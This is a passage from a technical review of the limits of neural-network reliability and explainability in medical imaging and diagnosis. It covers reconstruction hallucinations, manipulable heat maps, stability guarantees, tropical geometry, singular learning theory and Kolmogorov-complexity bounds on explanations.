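*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a systematic review, reports that the risk of hallucination grows as the number of measurements falls. Too much smoothing can imitate the "charcoal sign", a smudged dark area that suggests cancer, and lead to a false alarm. It can also remove a subtle finding next to the capsule around the prostate, so that a cancer is missed. The review recommends similar caution with neural networks and with conventional ways of speeding up a scan.

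### Stable networks that no algorithm can find

Even when the measurements contain enough information, training may not produce a stable network. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) showed in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that for some problems a stable and accurate network provably exists, but no algorithm can compute it, whatever the amount of data or computing power.

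The result depends on the accuracy required. The preprint *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* constructs cases in which no training algorithm can reach, for example, three correct digits with a probability above one half. An algorithm can reach two digits, but may need arbitrarily many training examples to do so, while one digit takes only a few. The same pattern can occur at ten, nine and eight digits, where it would make no difference to a scan.

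These are specially constructed cases, and MRI is not necessarily one of them. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) notes that the same line of work also proves that, under certain conditions, an algorithm can compute an accurate and stable network for problems such as reconstructing an image from sparse Fourier measurements.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a similar theorem for classifiers. For many simple classification problems, training a network of a fixed design gives one that is either inaccurate or unstable, although networks that are both accurate and stable exist.

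All these theorems are about when a network's output cannot be trusted, and they do not explain why the network gave that output. They are indirectly relevant to explanations because a diagnostic classifier often receives a reconstructed image. If the reconstruction contains a false lesion, the classifier may use it and a heat map may mark it. The heat map would then correctly show what the classifier relied on, even though the patient does not have the lesion.

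### Heat maps changed at will

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues changed images so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The network's class probabilities stayed almost the same, but its heat map turned into whatever picture the team had chosen.

This is possible because many heat maps depend on slopes. The simplest kind, as *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* describes it, is the derivative of the output with respect to the input image. A function can have stable values and very unstable slopes. Take

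$$F(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.001\,\sin(1000\,x_2).$$

The second term is a fine ripple that changes the output by at most 0.001 in either direction. The slopes are 1 for *x*₁ and cos(1000*x*₂) for *x*₂. At *x*₂ = 0 both slopes are 1, so the two features seem equally important. At *x*₂ = 0.0016 the second slope is almost 0, and at 0.0031 it is almost −1. Someone who can change *x*₂ by a few thousandths can therefore give the second feature any importance between −1 and 1 while barely changing the prediction.

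Curvature measures how fast the slope changes. In this example, the Lipschitz constant is about 1.4 for the prediction but 1,000 for the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, in general, the change in a heat map of this kind is at most proportional to the largest curvature times the geodesic distance between the original and altered images. They measure this distance along the surface of images that have the same output.

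Their remedy is to reduce the curvature. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which returns 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers alone. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Dombrowski and colleagues replace it with a rounded version,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x)=\frac1\beta\ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big),$$

whose slope changes gradually. With *β* = 1, the slope rises only from 0.475 to 0.525 between *x* = −0.1 and *x* = 0.1. A smaller *β* gives a rounder function and a more stable map. The replacement is needed only for calculating the heat map, so the original network can go on making the predictions.

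But then the heat map explains a slightly different network from the one that makes the diagnosis. Smoothing away the ripple in the example would give importances of 1 and 0. That is a sensible summary, since *x*₂ hardly affects the output, but the wrong one for an auditor who wants to know where the heat map can be manipulated.

The experiment shows that two images that look the same and get the same prediction can have completely different heat maps. This matters even if a hospital considers this kind of tampering with its X-rays unlikely.

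### Repeatability on medical images

A heat map should also stay roughly the same if someone trains the network again. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun and colleagues, 2021) tested eight heat-map methods on chest X-rays with pneumothorax or pneumonia. It compared maps across separate training runs of the same network design and across different designs. For most methods, the maps agreed less well than the outputs of networks trained to locate the disease.

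They also tested the maps' plausibility, though not their faithfulness, with a score that is 1 if the highest-rated pixels match the area that experts had marked. For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to outline the collapsed lung. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596.

The third test does concern faithfulness. When Arun and colleagues replaced the networks' weights with random numbers, the maps changed too little for five of the eight methods on the pneumothorax images and for two methods on the pneumonia images.

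A heat map that ignores the network can be perfectly stable and still wrong. A method that only traced the edges in an X-ray would produce the same maps after every training run. It would also produce the same maps for a network that detects the edge of the lung and one that detects a chest drain, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

Other medical studies show how much a heat map's rating depends on the network and the test. *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* compared heat maps from three networks that diagnose drowning on CT scans taken after death. Their overlap with areas marked by human annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.48 for AlexNet, 0.34 for VGG16 and 0.14 for InResV2. InResV2's maps covered everything the annotators had marked, but only because they were so coarse that they also covered much else.

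*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* assessed heat maps for brain tumours on MRI and COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using two measures of how well the pixels marked as most important preserve the network's answer. Several methods, including Grad-CAM, gave maps that looked clinically sensible. But random maps sometimes scored better than maps from established methods on one of the measures.

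A more demanding test of repeatability also varies the patients. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* describes 20 training runs on different random samples of 10,000 brain scans, with age and gender as the labels. It compares the importance of whole brain regions and networks instead of single pixels, and reports robust estimates. Adding up importance over a region probably helps because small shifts in a map cancel out, but it also makes the explanation less detailed.

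### Guarantees for explanations

Some researchers have tried to prove that an explanation is stable instead of testing it on examples. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) deals with explanations that mark each feature as important or unimportant. Suppose an X-ray has 100 patches, the explanation marks ten of them as important, and the network still reports pneumothorax when the other 90 are hidden. The explanation is stable if uncovering a few more patches doesn't change the network's answer.

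This property guarantees that the marked patches are enough to produce the answer and that adding a little more information will not change it. It does not guarantee that similar X-rays get similar explanations, which was the property studied in the earlier experiments.

The method obtains the guarantee by smoothing the classifier. It makes many copies of the image, keeps each visible patch in a copy with probability *λ*, and averages the classifier's scores. An extra patch appears in only a share *λ* of the copies, so it can change an average score by at most *λ*. Suppose *λ* is 1/8 and the two leading diagnoses score 0.8 and 0.2. Each extra patch can lower the first score and raise the second by at most 1/8 each, narrowing the 0.6 gap by at most 0.25. Two extra patches therefore cannot change the leading diagnosis, but three might.

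A smaller *λ* gives a stronger guarantee, but the classifier then sees less of each image and may become less accurate. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, criticise earlier methods for smoothing heavily and still giving overly cautious guarantees. They propose soft stability, which is the probability that the answer stays the same when someone uncovers a random selection of extra features. One can estimate it by sampling. To be within *ε* of the true value with probability at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough to try

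$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

selections. With *ε* and *δ* both at 0.1, that is 150. The method works for any classifier and any attribution method, and Jin and colleagues find that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability than heavy smoothing.

An average over random selections can hide a rare but important failure. Suppose one of the 90 hidden patches contains a chest drain, and uncovering it would reverse the answer. If one uncovers a single patch at random, the answer stays the same in 89 of 90 cases, so the soft stability is almost 99%. A guarantee against every possible addition would not hold here, because it would have to cover the patch with the drain. Both papers tested their methods on vision and language tasks, and neither method seems to have been tried on a medical model.

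### Stable explanations for an Alzheimer's model

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, worked on a language model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. They took participants' records from ADNI, a large Alzheimer's study, and turned them into text that included demographic details and cognitive test results. Their best model, a version of ModernBERT, distinguished people with Alzheimer's from healthy people with 72% accuracy.

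Different attribution methods often disagree about such a model. Mamalakis and colleagues applied six of them to the last layer's activations and to the features a sparse autoencoder extracts from those activations. They then trained another network, the explanation optimiser, to produce a single explanation for each text. They trained it to stay close to a weighted average of the six methods' explanations and to score well on sparseness and stability.

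The two stability scores resemble Lipschitz constants, so lower is better. One compares the relative change in the explanation with the relative change in the input, and the other with the relative change in the model's output.

| Explanation (ADNI, Alzheimer's / healthy) | Relative to input | Relative to output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 5.61 / 5.62 | 16.93 / 16.93 |
| Optimiser without the autoencoder | 5.05 / 5.07 | 16.35 / 16.38 |
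| Optimiser with the autoencoder | 1.62 / 1.00 | 12.93 / 12.30 |

The optimiser with the autoencoder is clearly the most stable, but stability was one of its training goals, so a good score was to be expected. (In the printed formula for the training loss, the stability scores appear as reciprocals, which would reward *unstable* explanations if the scores have the same meaning as in the results. This may be a misprint.)

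The scores were even better on BrainLat, a Latin American data set that the team had not used for training, where they fell to 0.68 and 0.47 relative to the input. But the model's accuracy on BrainLat was only 55%. It is unclear from the main text whether this figure is for two diagnoses or three. If it is for two, the study's most stable explanations were for predictions little better than chance.

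Mamalakis and colleagues gave the highlighted parts of the texts to ChatGPT-5.1 to check whether the explanations made clinical sense. Without the autoencoder, the explanations concentrated on artefacts of the task, such as the number of instructions or patterns that looked like labels. With it, they highlighted signs of cognitive impairment and demographic risk factors. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude from this that the autoencoder makes the explanations more reliable.

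However, the more stable explanation could be the wrong one, because a model with an accuracy of 72% may well have relied on artefacts in the generated text, much as the newsgroup classifier may have relied on e-mail addresses. Removing the artefacts and measuring how much the model's scores change would help to settle the question.

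## Algebraic geometry: theory and small models, with medical use still to be shown

Algebraic geometry studies shapes defined by polynomial equations, such as the circle *x*² + *y*² = 1. Researchers apply it to neural networks in two ways. Tropical geometry describes how a network's output depends on its input, and singular learning theory describes how its error depends on its weights. A limited search found no studies that apply singular learning theory to a medical model, and it is unclear whether anyone has applied tropical geometry to one.

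### An exact formula for each patient

Many networks, including the DenseNets that read chest X-rays, are built from ReLU units, which return a weighted sum of their inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative. Suppose a network with two such units turns two blood values into a risk score *F*:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-4),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad F=2h_1-h_2.$$

For a patient with the values (3, 2), both sums are positive, so both units are on and *F* = 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 4) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 8, which gives a score of 1. The formula is different for patients whose values switch on different units.

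| Units switched on | Formula for *F* | Example patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 8 | (3, 2) | 1 |
| Only *h*₁ | 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 8 | (2, 3) | 2 |
| Only *h*₂ | −*x*₁ + *x*₂ | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Neither | 0 | (1, 2) | 0 |

The network thus divides the possible patients into four regions and is exactly linear in each. LIME also explains a prediction with a linear formula, but it fits its formula to the network's outputs, whereas the formula here gives the network's exact output for every patient in the region. Increasing the first blood value raises the score in two regions, lowers it in the third and has no effect in the fourth.

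The link to algebraic geometry comes from Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*. In tropical arithmetic, "adding" two numbers means taking the larger one, "multiplying" them means adding them, and "dividing" means subtracting. A tropical polynomial is then the largest of several linear expressions. The example network is a fraction of two such polynomials:

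$$F=\max(x_2,\;2x_1+3x_2-8)-\max(x_2,\;x_1).$$

Zhang and colleagues proved that ReLU networks with whole-number weights compute exactly the tropical rational functions. The restriction to whole numbers matters little, because fractions can approximate any weights and multiplying out the denominators then gives whole numbers. The theorem doesn't cover language models such as OLMo, whose attention layers multiply activations together.

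### How far the formula reaches

Suppose a doctor wants to know how high the second blood value of the patient at (3, 2) would have to be for a score of 5. The correct answer is 3.5. The patient's formula gives 3.33 because it doesn't account for *h*₂ switching off when the value reaches 3.

Every unit adds a boundary like this one, and the formula stops being exact at the nearest boundary. If brightening an X-ray by 10 grey levels switched 100,000 units on or off at evenly spaced points, each formula would hold for a change of only 0.0001 grey levels. A real classifier's regions may be larger, but someone would have to measure them to find out.

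The simplest heat maps already show the coefficients of the local formula, which are its slopes. For a single patient, tropical geometry therefore adds little to such a map, and the explanation it gives can change just as abruptly when the patient's data cross a boundary.

Listing all the formulas would describe the whole network, but there are usually far too many. A counting formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper limits the number of regions for one layer of *m* units with *d* inputs to

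$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{m}{j}.$$

With two units and two inputs, the limit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions. With 30 units and the 49 clinical features from the lung-transplant study, which had 252 patients, the limit is 2³⁰, or more than a billion. A trained network may have far fewer regions than the limit, but extra layers can increase the number exponentially.

So far, researchers have mainly used the theory to compare what different network designs can compute. *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (2024) provides open-source software for this. Mines Paris – PSL's *Reliable, sober, and explainable AI* (2026) lists tropical geometry among its research centre's tools but reports no medical result for it.

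### Different weights, the same function

Doubling all the numbers inside *h*₁ and halving its weight in the score would leave the example network's result the same for every patient. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025), an overview of algebraic methods for neural networks, describes work that uses tropical geometry to find such equivalent sets of weights. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how freely a trained network's weights can change without changing its results.

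Suppose two models, each with weights *a* and *b*, are trained to output zero. The first has two separate outputs, *a* and *b*, so its loss (its error on the data) is *a*² + *b*², which is zero only when both weights are zero. The second multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, so its loss is *a*²*b*², which is zero when either weight is zero. The weights that give the second model zero loss form two lines that cross at the origin. The crossing is a singularity, a point where this set is not a smooth curve.

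The models can be compared by the area where the loss is below a tolerance *ε*, with both weights ranging from −1 to 1. This region is a disc with area π*ε* for *a*² + *b*², and a cross-shaped region with area 4√*ε* (1 + ½ ln(1/*ε*)) for *a*²*b*².

| Tolerance *ε* | Share of weights with *a*² + *b*² < *ε* | Share of weights with *a*²*b*² < *ε* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |

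Dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the disc by 100 but the cross only by about 6. In general, for small *ε*, the volume of good weights near a solution follows the law

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent *λ* is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for *a*² + *b*² and ½ for *a*²*b*², whose logarithm comes from *m* = 2. If the data determine every weight, *λ* is half the number of weights. A lower *λ* means a more degenerate solution, which in this theory is also simpler because its weights can be specified less precisely. The proof of the law uses a theorem from algebraic geometry about resolving singularities.

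The coefficient may partly explain why a network learns a shortcut. A Bayesian calculation with *n* training cases tends to favour the solution with the lowest value of *nL* + *λ* ln *n*, where *L* is the solution's average loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that detecting the chest drain gives *L* = 0.10 and *λ* = 20, while detecting the edge of the lung gives *L* = 0.09 and *λ* = 100. With 1,000 films the totals are 238 and 781, so the calculation favours the drain. With 100,000 films they are 10,230 and 10,151, so it favours the lung edge. Ordinary training is not a Bayesian calculation, but *Patterning* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, explicitly assumes that training finds the solutions such a calculation favours.

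### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate *λ* by sampling. Starting from the trained weights *w*\*, they take many small steps, each of which combines a push towards lower loss, a pull back to the start and random noise. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\ln n}\,\big[\text{average loss at the sampled weights}-L(w^*)\big].$$

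If random changes to the weights barely increase the loss, the estimated coefficient is low. The estimates were accurate for simple linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the correct value is known from theory. In an image classifier, training settings that lowered the coefficient, such as larger steps and smaller batches of images, also raised the accuracy on new images.

The true coefficient is unknown for large language models, so in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) looked for an independent check on its estimates. They compressed Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Models with higher estimated coefficients could usually be compressed less. When the models were compressed by storing their weights less precisely, the relationship was linear over much of the training.

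A single number for a whole network can't explain a diagnosis. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) therefore tested whether coefficients for separate parts of a network show what those parts do. They used Pythia-1B, which has 144 attention heads and MLPs, on the task of closing nested brackets. They first switched parts off and altered their outputs to identify 26 that carry out the task. They estimated each part's coefficient and compared it with the effect of switching the part off. The rank correlation across the 144 parts was 0.64, but it fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

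The study also casts doubt on the usual sampling method. At this scale, the random steps moved each weight by several times its typical size, so the samples described networks that made different predictions. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this left samples that reflected only the pull. When Ji and colleagues instead kept to weights that preserved the predictions, the curvature of the loss, which the Fisher information measures, accounted for almost the entire estimate. Curvature can fail in principle, as it does for *a*²*b*², which has no curvature where its two lines cross, but in Pythia-1B looking beyond curvature made almost no difference close to the trained weights.

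### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use the same kind of sampling to ask how part of a network responds to a change in the training data. They mix a small share *h* of other data, such as computer code, into the original data. The susceptibility is the rate at which some measured quantity *φ* then changes:

$$\chi=\frac1{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\langle\varphi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi,\Delta L).$$

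Here ⟨*φ*⟩ is the average of *φ* over the sampled weights, *β* controls how strongly the samples favour a low loss, and Δ*L* is the loss on the added data minus the loss on the original data. The second form can be estimated without retraining, by varying the weights around the trained network and recording whether *φ* and Δ*L* rise together.

Baker and colleagues did this for the 16 attention heads of a language model with 3 million weights. For each head, *φ* was the increase in loss when only that head's weights varied, and the added data was a single token in its context. They then looked for the main patterns in the resulting table of heads and tokens. The strongest distinguished the beginnings of words from their ends. The second strongest separated the other heads from the five in the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Earlier work had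 identified these five heads by other means, and the separation appeared in all four training runs.

The method found a real mechanism, but the pattern explained only 1.83% of the variation in one layer and 0.39% in the other. Someone who didn't know about the induction circuit might have dismissed the pattern as noise. Baker and colleagues say their main limitation is the quality of the sampling.

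Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, then studied a model with 14 million weights, using 780,000 tokens in context. They grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities into 510 clusters. Asterisks that meant multiplication fell into different clusters from those that marked italics, while different letters used as variables shared a cluster. About half of the clusters (50.8%) matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in a larger Pythia model. The clusters also persisted in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, although a new search of those models produced fewer clusters. A clinical model might similarly separate the two meanings of "discharge", from a hospital and from a wound, but this has not been tested.

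### Correcting a known bias

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) is the study closest to the chest drain problem. Its model, which has 9 billion weights and scores chatbot answers, had learned to prefer long, heavily formatted ones. The researchers calculated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's loss on three kinds of test: easy ones, where the better answer was also longer or more formatted; hard ones, where the better answer was plainer; and neutral ones. They then changed how much each pair counted in training, to improve the hard cases at the expense of the easy ones, and trained the model again.

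| Test cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Neutral | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The model relied less on style, but it did not become more accurate overall. Kina and Petersen's rescaling of their pneumothorax classifier involved a similar trade-off. Wang and colleagues had also used the test cases to choose the weights, so some improvement on those cases was to be expected.

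One large side effect was that accuracy on easy questions about sensitive topics, which the chatbot should answer, fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The team used the weights to trace much of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and a further experiment confirmed this. This kind of explanation is useful because it identifies the training examples behind a fault.

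About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and the team swapped the better and worse answers in those pairs. Doing the same for an X-ray classifier would mean training it on deliberately wrong diagnoses, so a medical version would need another way to handle negative weights.

### A first medical test

A first test could check whether susceptibilities show when a scan classifier learns a known shortcut. It could follow the approach of Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a network to predict the motion of colliding particles and found that a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions. To vary the data, they gave each example *x* the weight *e*^{*hψ*(*x*)}, where *ψ* is a meaningful property of the example.

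For chest X-rays, *ψ* could be 1 if drain and pneumothorax are both present or both absent, and 0 if only one is present. The measured quantity *φ* would be the loss on films with only one of them. A positive susceptibility would then mean that more films of the matching kind would make the network worse on the others, as one would expect of a network that relies on drains. The test could run as follows:

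1. Train several networks on films in which drains and pneumothorax usually occur together, and several on films in which they are unrelated.
2. Save the weights at many points during training and calculate the susceptibility at each.
3. At the same points, digitally remove the drains from test films and record how much the scores change.
4. Check whether the susceptibility turns positive when the network begins to react to the drains, and only in the first group of networks.
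5. Compare the result with simpler warning signs, such as the curvature of the loss or the plain loss on films with only one of the two.

Even a clear success would have limited practical value, because anyone who has labelled the drains can compare the AUROC on films with and without them. A harder test would withhold the labels. Researchers would calculate a susceptibility for each film, group similar films as Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens, and ask a radiologist to describe each group. For comparison, a second radiologist would spend the same time reading the classifier's errors, which is how Oakden-Rayner found the drains.

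## Algorithmic information theory: short explanations and a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

A doctor can read a few sentences about a diagnosis, but the model behind it may have billions of weights. Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Researchers have used it to work out what a short explanation must leave out. Their results are theoretical, but they help us judge an attempt to replace a large medical model with a very small one.

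### The shortest program

The length of that shortest program, in bits, is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of "01" repeated a million times. One line of code can print this two-million-character string. A list of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no such short program, so its shortest program has to contain more or less the whole list. The exact length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for another.

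The complexity of a diagnostic model is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every possible patient. An explanation is a shorter program that gives roughly the same outputs.

### More rules than explanations

Suppose a model bases its diagnosis on ten findings, each present or absent. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, types of patient. A diagnostic rule answers yes or no for each type, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

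Suppose that an explanation must be shorter than 100 bits, which is about 14 characters of plain text. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹ such explanations, which is just under 2¹⁰⁰, and each describes at most one rule exactly. The share of rules with a short exact explanation is therefore less than 2¹⁰⁰/2¹⁰²⁴, or about one in 10²⁷⁸. A better language would not help, because it would have no more short descriptions.

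Every rule can be explained exactly by a table of all its answers, but the table is long. It takes 1,024 bits for ten findings and about a million bits, or 150,000 characters, for twenty.

Trained models, however, are not random rules. "Diagnose the disease if at least three findings are present" covers all 1,024 cases in one line, and a model that performs well on new patients must have picked up some regularity of this kind. An explanation can also be shorter if some error is allowed. If a model follows the three-findings rule except for three types of patient, an exact explanation has to list the exceptions, at ten bits each. An explanation that omits them is wrong about 3 of the 1,024 types. Whether that matters depends on how common those patients are and what happens to them.

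Tolerating errors is not enough by itself. If an explanation may be wrong about a quarter of the patient types, it can acceptably describe up to about 2⁸³¹ rules, so all the explanations shorter than 100 bits together cover less than one rule in 10²⁸. The reply therefore depends mainly on trained models being regular, which the counting argument does not address.

### Rao's gap between model and explanation

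Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a general theory on this idea. A model is a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation is another function *g* that approximates *f* and that people can interpret. Rao measures the simplicity of *g* by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*g*), and its error *E*(*f*, *g*) either as an average over patients or as the worst case. The smallest error that an explanation of at most *k* bits can achieve is

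$$\varepsilon_f(k)=\inf_{K(g)\le k}E(f,g).$$

The main theorem is that if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then *f* and *g* give different outputs for at least one input. This is because if *g* agreed with *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. Then *f* would have a program shorter than its shortest program, which is impossible.

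The theorem guarantees only that the explanation differs from the model on at least one input. It applies both to an explanation that is wrong about a single type of patient and to one that is wrong half the time. Rao also derives a minimum for the worst-case error, equal to the smallest possible gap between two different outputs. For a risk score rounded to three decimals, this minimum is only 0.001.

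Rao also makes a stronger claim about random rules, that even an explanation almost as long as the full table must be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation could store the answers for 60% of the patient types and give the rest whichever answer is more common among them. It would then be wrong about at most 20% of the inputs. Rao's argument works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, which includes the 100-bit example.

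The theory makes some assumptions that matter in medicine. It requires an explanation to produce outputs for other patients, so LIME's formula qualifies but a heat map does not. It considers all possible inputs, including combinations of findings that no patient has. It also uses shortness as a proxy for interpretability, although a short program can be unreadable, for example if it scrambles the patient's data a thousand times before producing an output. Suzuki and Wang more cautiously treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability.

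For models whose output changes gradually, Rao constructs an explanation of any desired accuracy by dividing the range of each input into steps and storing one output for each cell of the resulting grid. With ten steps per input, two blood values make 100 cells, while the 49 clinical features of the lung-transplant study would make 10⁴⁹. The grid gives only an upper limit on the length of the explanation needed. For example, a weighted sum of 49 features has a short exact description, and fewer cells are needed if real patients occupy only a small part of the grid.

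According to Rao, explanations for a single patient's neighbourhood can be much shorter, which would favour methods such as LIME and SHAP. The proof is sound where the model's output is nearly constant. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof splits the patients into small regions with one output each but does not count the bits needed to store those outputs.

Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once. He lists guidance from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, among the rules that may require too much. The gap theorem doesn't establish this conclusion for average error, because an explanation that is wrong about one rare type of patient may well have a negligible average error.

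### Models that write reports

Suzuki and Wang add the difficulty of the task to the calculation. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(X)\big]\;\gtrsim\;\mathbb{E}\big[C(Y\mid X)\big].$$

Here *Q*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct output *Y* for the input *X*, and *C*(*Y* | *X*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *Y* from *X*. *ℓ*(*X*) is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation, from which a fixed program could recompute the model's output probabilities for that input.

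Suppose a model writes radiology reports, and the correct report for a scan takes 3,000 bits to describe even with the scan at hand. If the model gives this report a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a completely faithful explanation needs about 2,000 bits, or some 290 characters. If a better model gives it a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the explanation needs about 2,500 bits.

The inequality barely constrains explanations of a yes-or-no diagnosis. A program of a few bits can output "yes" whatever the scan shows, so the right-hand side is at most a small constant. The result therefore limits explanations of models that generate long texts or images, but hardly affects the classifiers in most medical studies. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work, but recommend aiming for them and explaining only what matters for the application.

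### Estimating a length that nobody can compute

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, it could be included in a second program that goes through all possible strings in order and prints the first with a complexity above a million bits. This second program might be 10,000 bits long, which is a contradiction, because a string with that complexity can only be printed by a program longer than a million bits.

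Any program that works gives an upper limit on the complexity, but there is no general way to show that a shorter one doesn't exist. Researchers therefore use substitutes. The simplest is the size of the compressed file, although ordinary compression misses many regularities, such as the one that lets a short program print any number of digits of π. Rao instead counts the bits needed to write down a model of a given kind. For a decision tree with *T* nodes, this count grows roughly as *T* log *T*.

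Minimum description length, a principle from the information theorist Jorma Rissanen, adds the length of a rule to the length of the corrections it needs, and chooses the rule with the lowest total. Suppose we want to describe the yes-or-no answers that a model gave for 1,000 patients, and have three candidate rules:

| Length of the rule | Patients it gets wrong | Bits to list those patients | Total |
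|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 100 | 464 | 514 |
| 200 bits | 20 | 138 | 338 |
| 600 bits | 0 | 0 | 600 |

The 200-bit rule wins. The exact rule spends 400 extra bits to avoid 138 bits of corrections.

This rule explains the model because it was calculated from the model's answers. The same calculation on the patients' true diagnoses would give a new diagnostic rule, which might be unrelated to how the model works.

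### Programs as causes

Zenil, Kiani and colleagues object to both substitutes in *Algorithmic Causal Deconvolution of Intertwined Data and Networks by Generating Mechanism* (2018). They argue that a compressed file is "almost impossible to decipher" and cannot predict new data, and that minimum description length uses weaker models of computation than a full programming language. They want to find the short programs directly.

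The method runs a very large number of tiny programs in advance and records in a table how often each small pattern comes out. A pattern that short programs often produce is simple. A pattern's estimated complexity is −log₂ *m* plus a constant, where *m* is its frequency. To handle a larger object, the method cuts it into pieces, looks up each distinct piece in the table and adds the base-2 logarithm of its number of copies. A piece with a complexity of 20 bits that occurs eight times adds 23 bits to the total instead of 160.

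Zenil and colleagues use these estimates to separate data that mix several mechanisms, on the principle that parts with the same source should need programs of the same length. They tested this on networks and on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour by a fixed rule. They describe the work as mostly conceptual. "Causal" here refers to a program that could have generated the data, but a different process might have generated the same data, just as different equations could produce the same scans in the section on counterfactual images.

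Applying the method to patients' gene networks or brain recordings would describe the patients. Explaining a medical model would require applying the method to the model's activations or answers. Zenil and colleagues mention the possibility of opening up an image network and separating its features by their likely sources. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this with a medical model.

### A 7-billion-weight model of DNA in blood

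Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token is either one letter of the genetic code or a mark for a methyl group, a chemical attachment that helps control which genes are active. The abstract of *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes three versions, the largest with 7 billion weights, and claims high accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

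For the Alzheimer's test, Prima Mente used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been clinically diagnosed with the disease. Patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The team kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between the relevant cell types. Another network combined the fragment embeddings into one for each region, combined those into one for each person, and made the prediction.

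Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining AI models, then investigated what the prediction rested on. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes these steps:

1. Train probes on the activations in Pleiades' last layer. They could read off a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its place in the genome less well.
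2. Break the same activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, and use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
3. Calculate seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions. This gives 2,478 candidates.
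4. Replace each measurement by its rank among the same person's regions.
5. Resample the training patients 100 times and keep the measures that prove useful in at least 90 of the samples. Eleven remained.
6. Train a logistic regression on those eleven.

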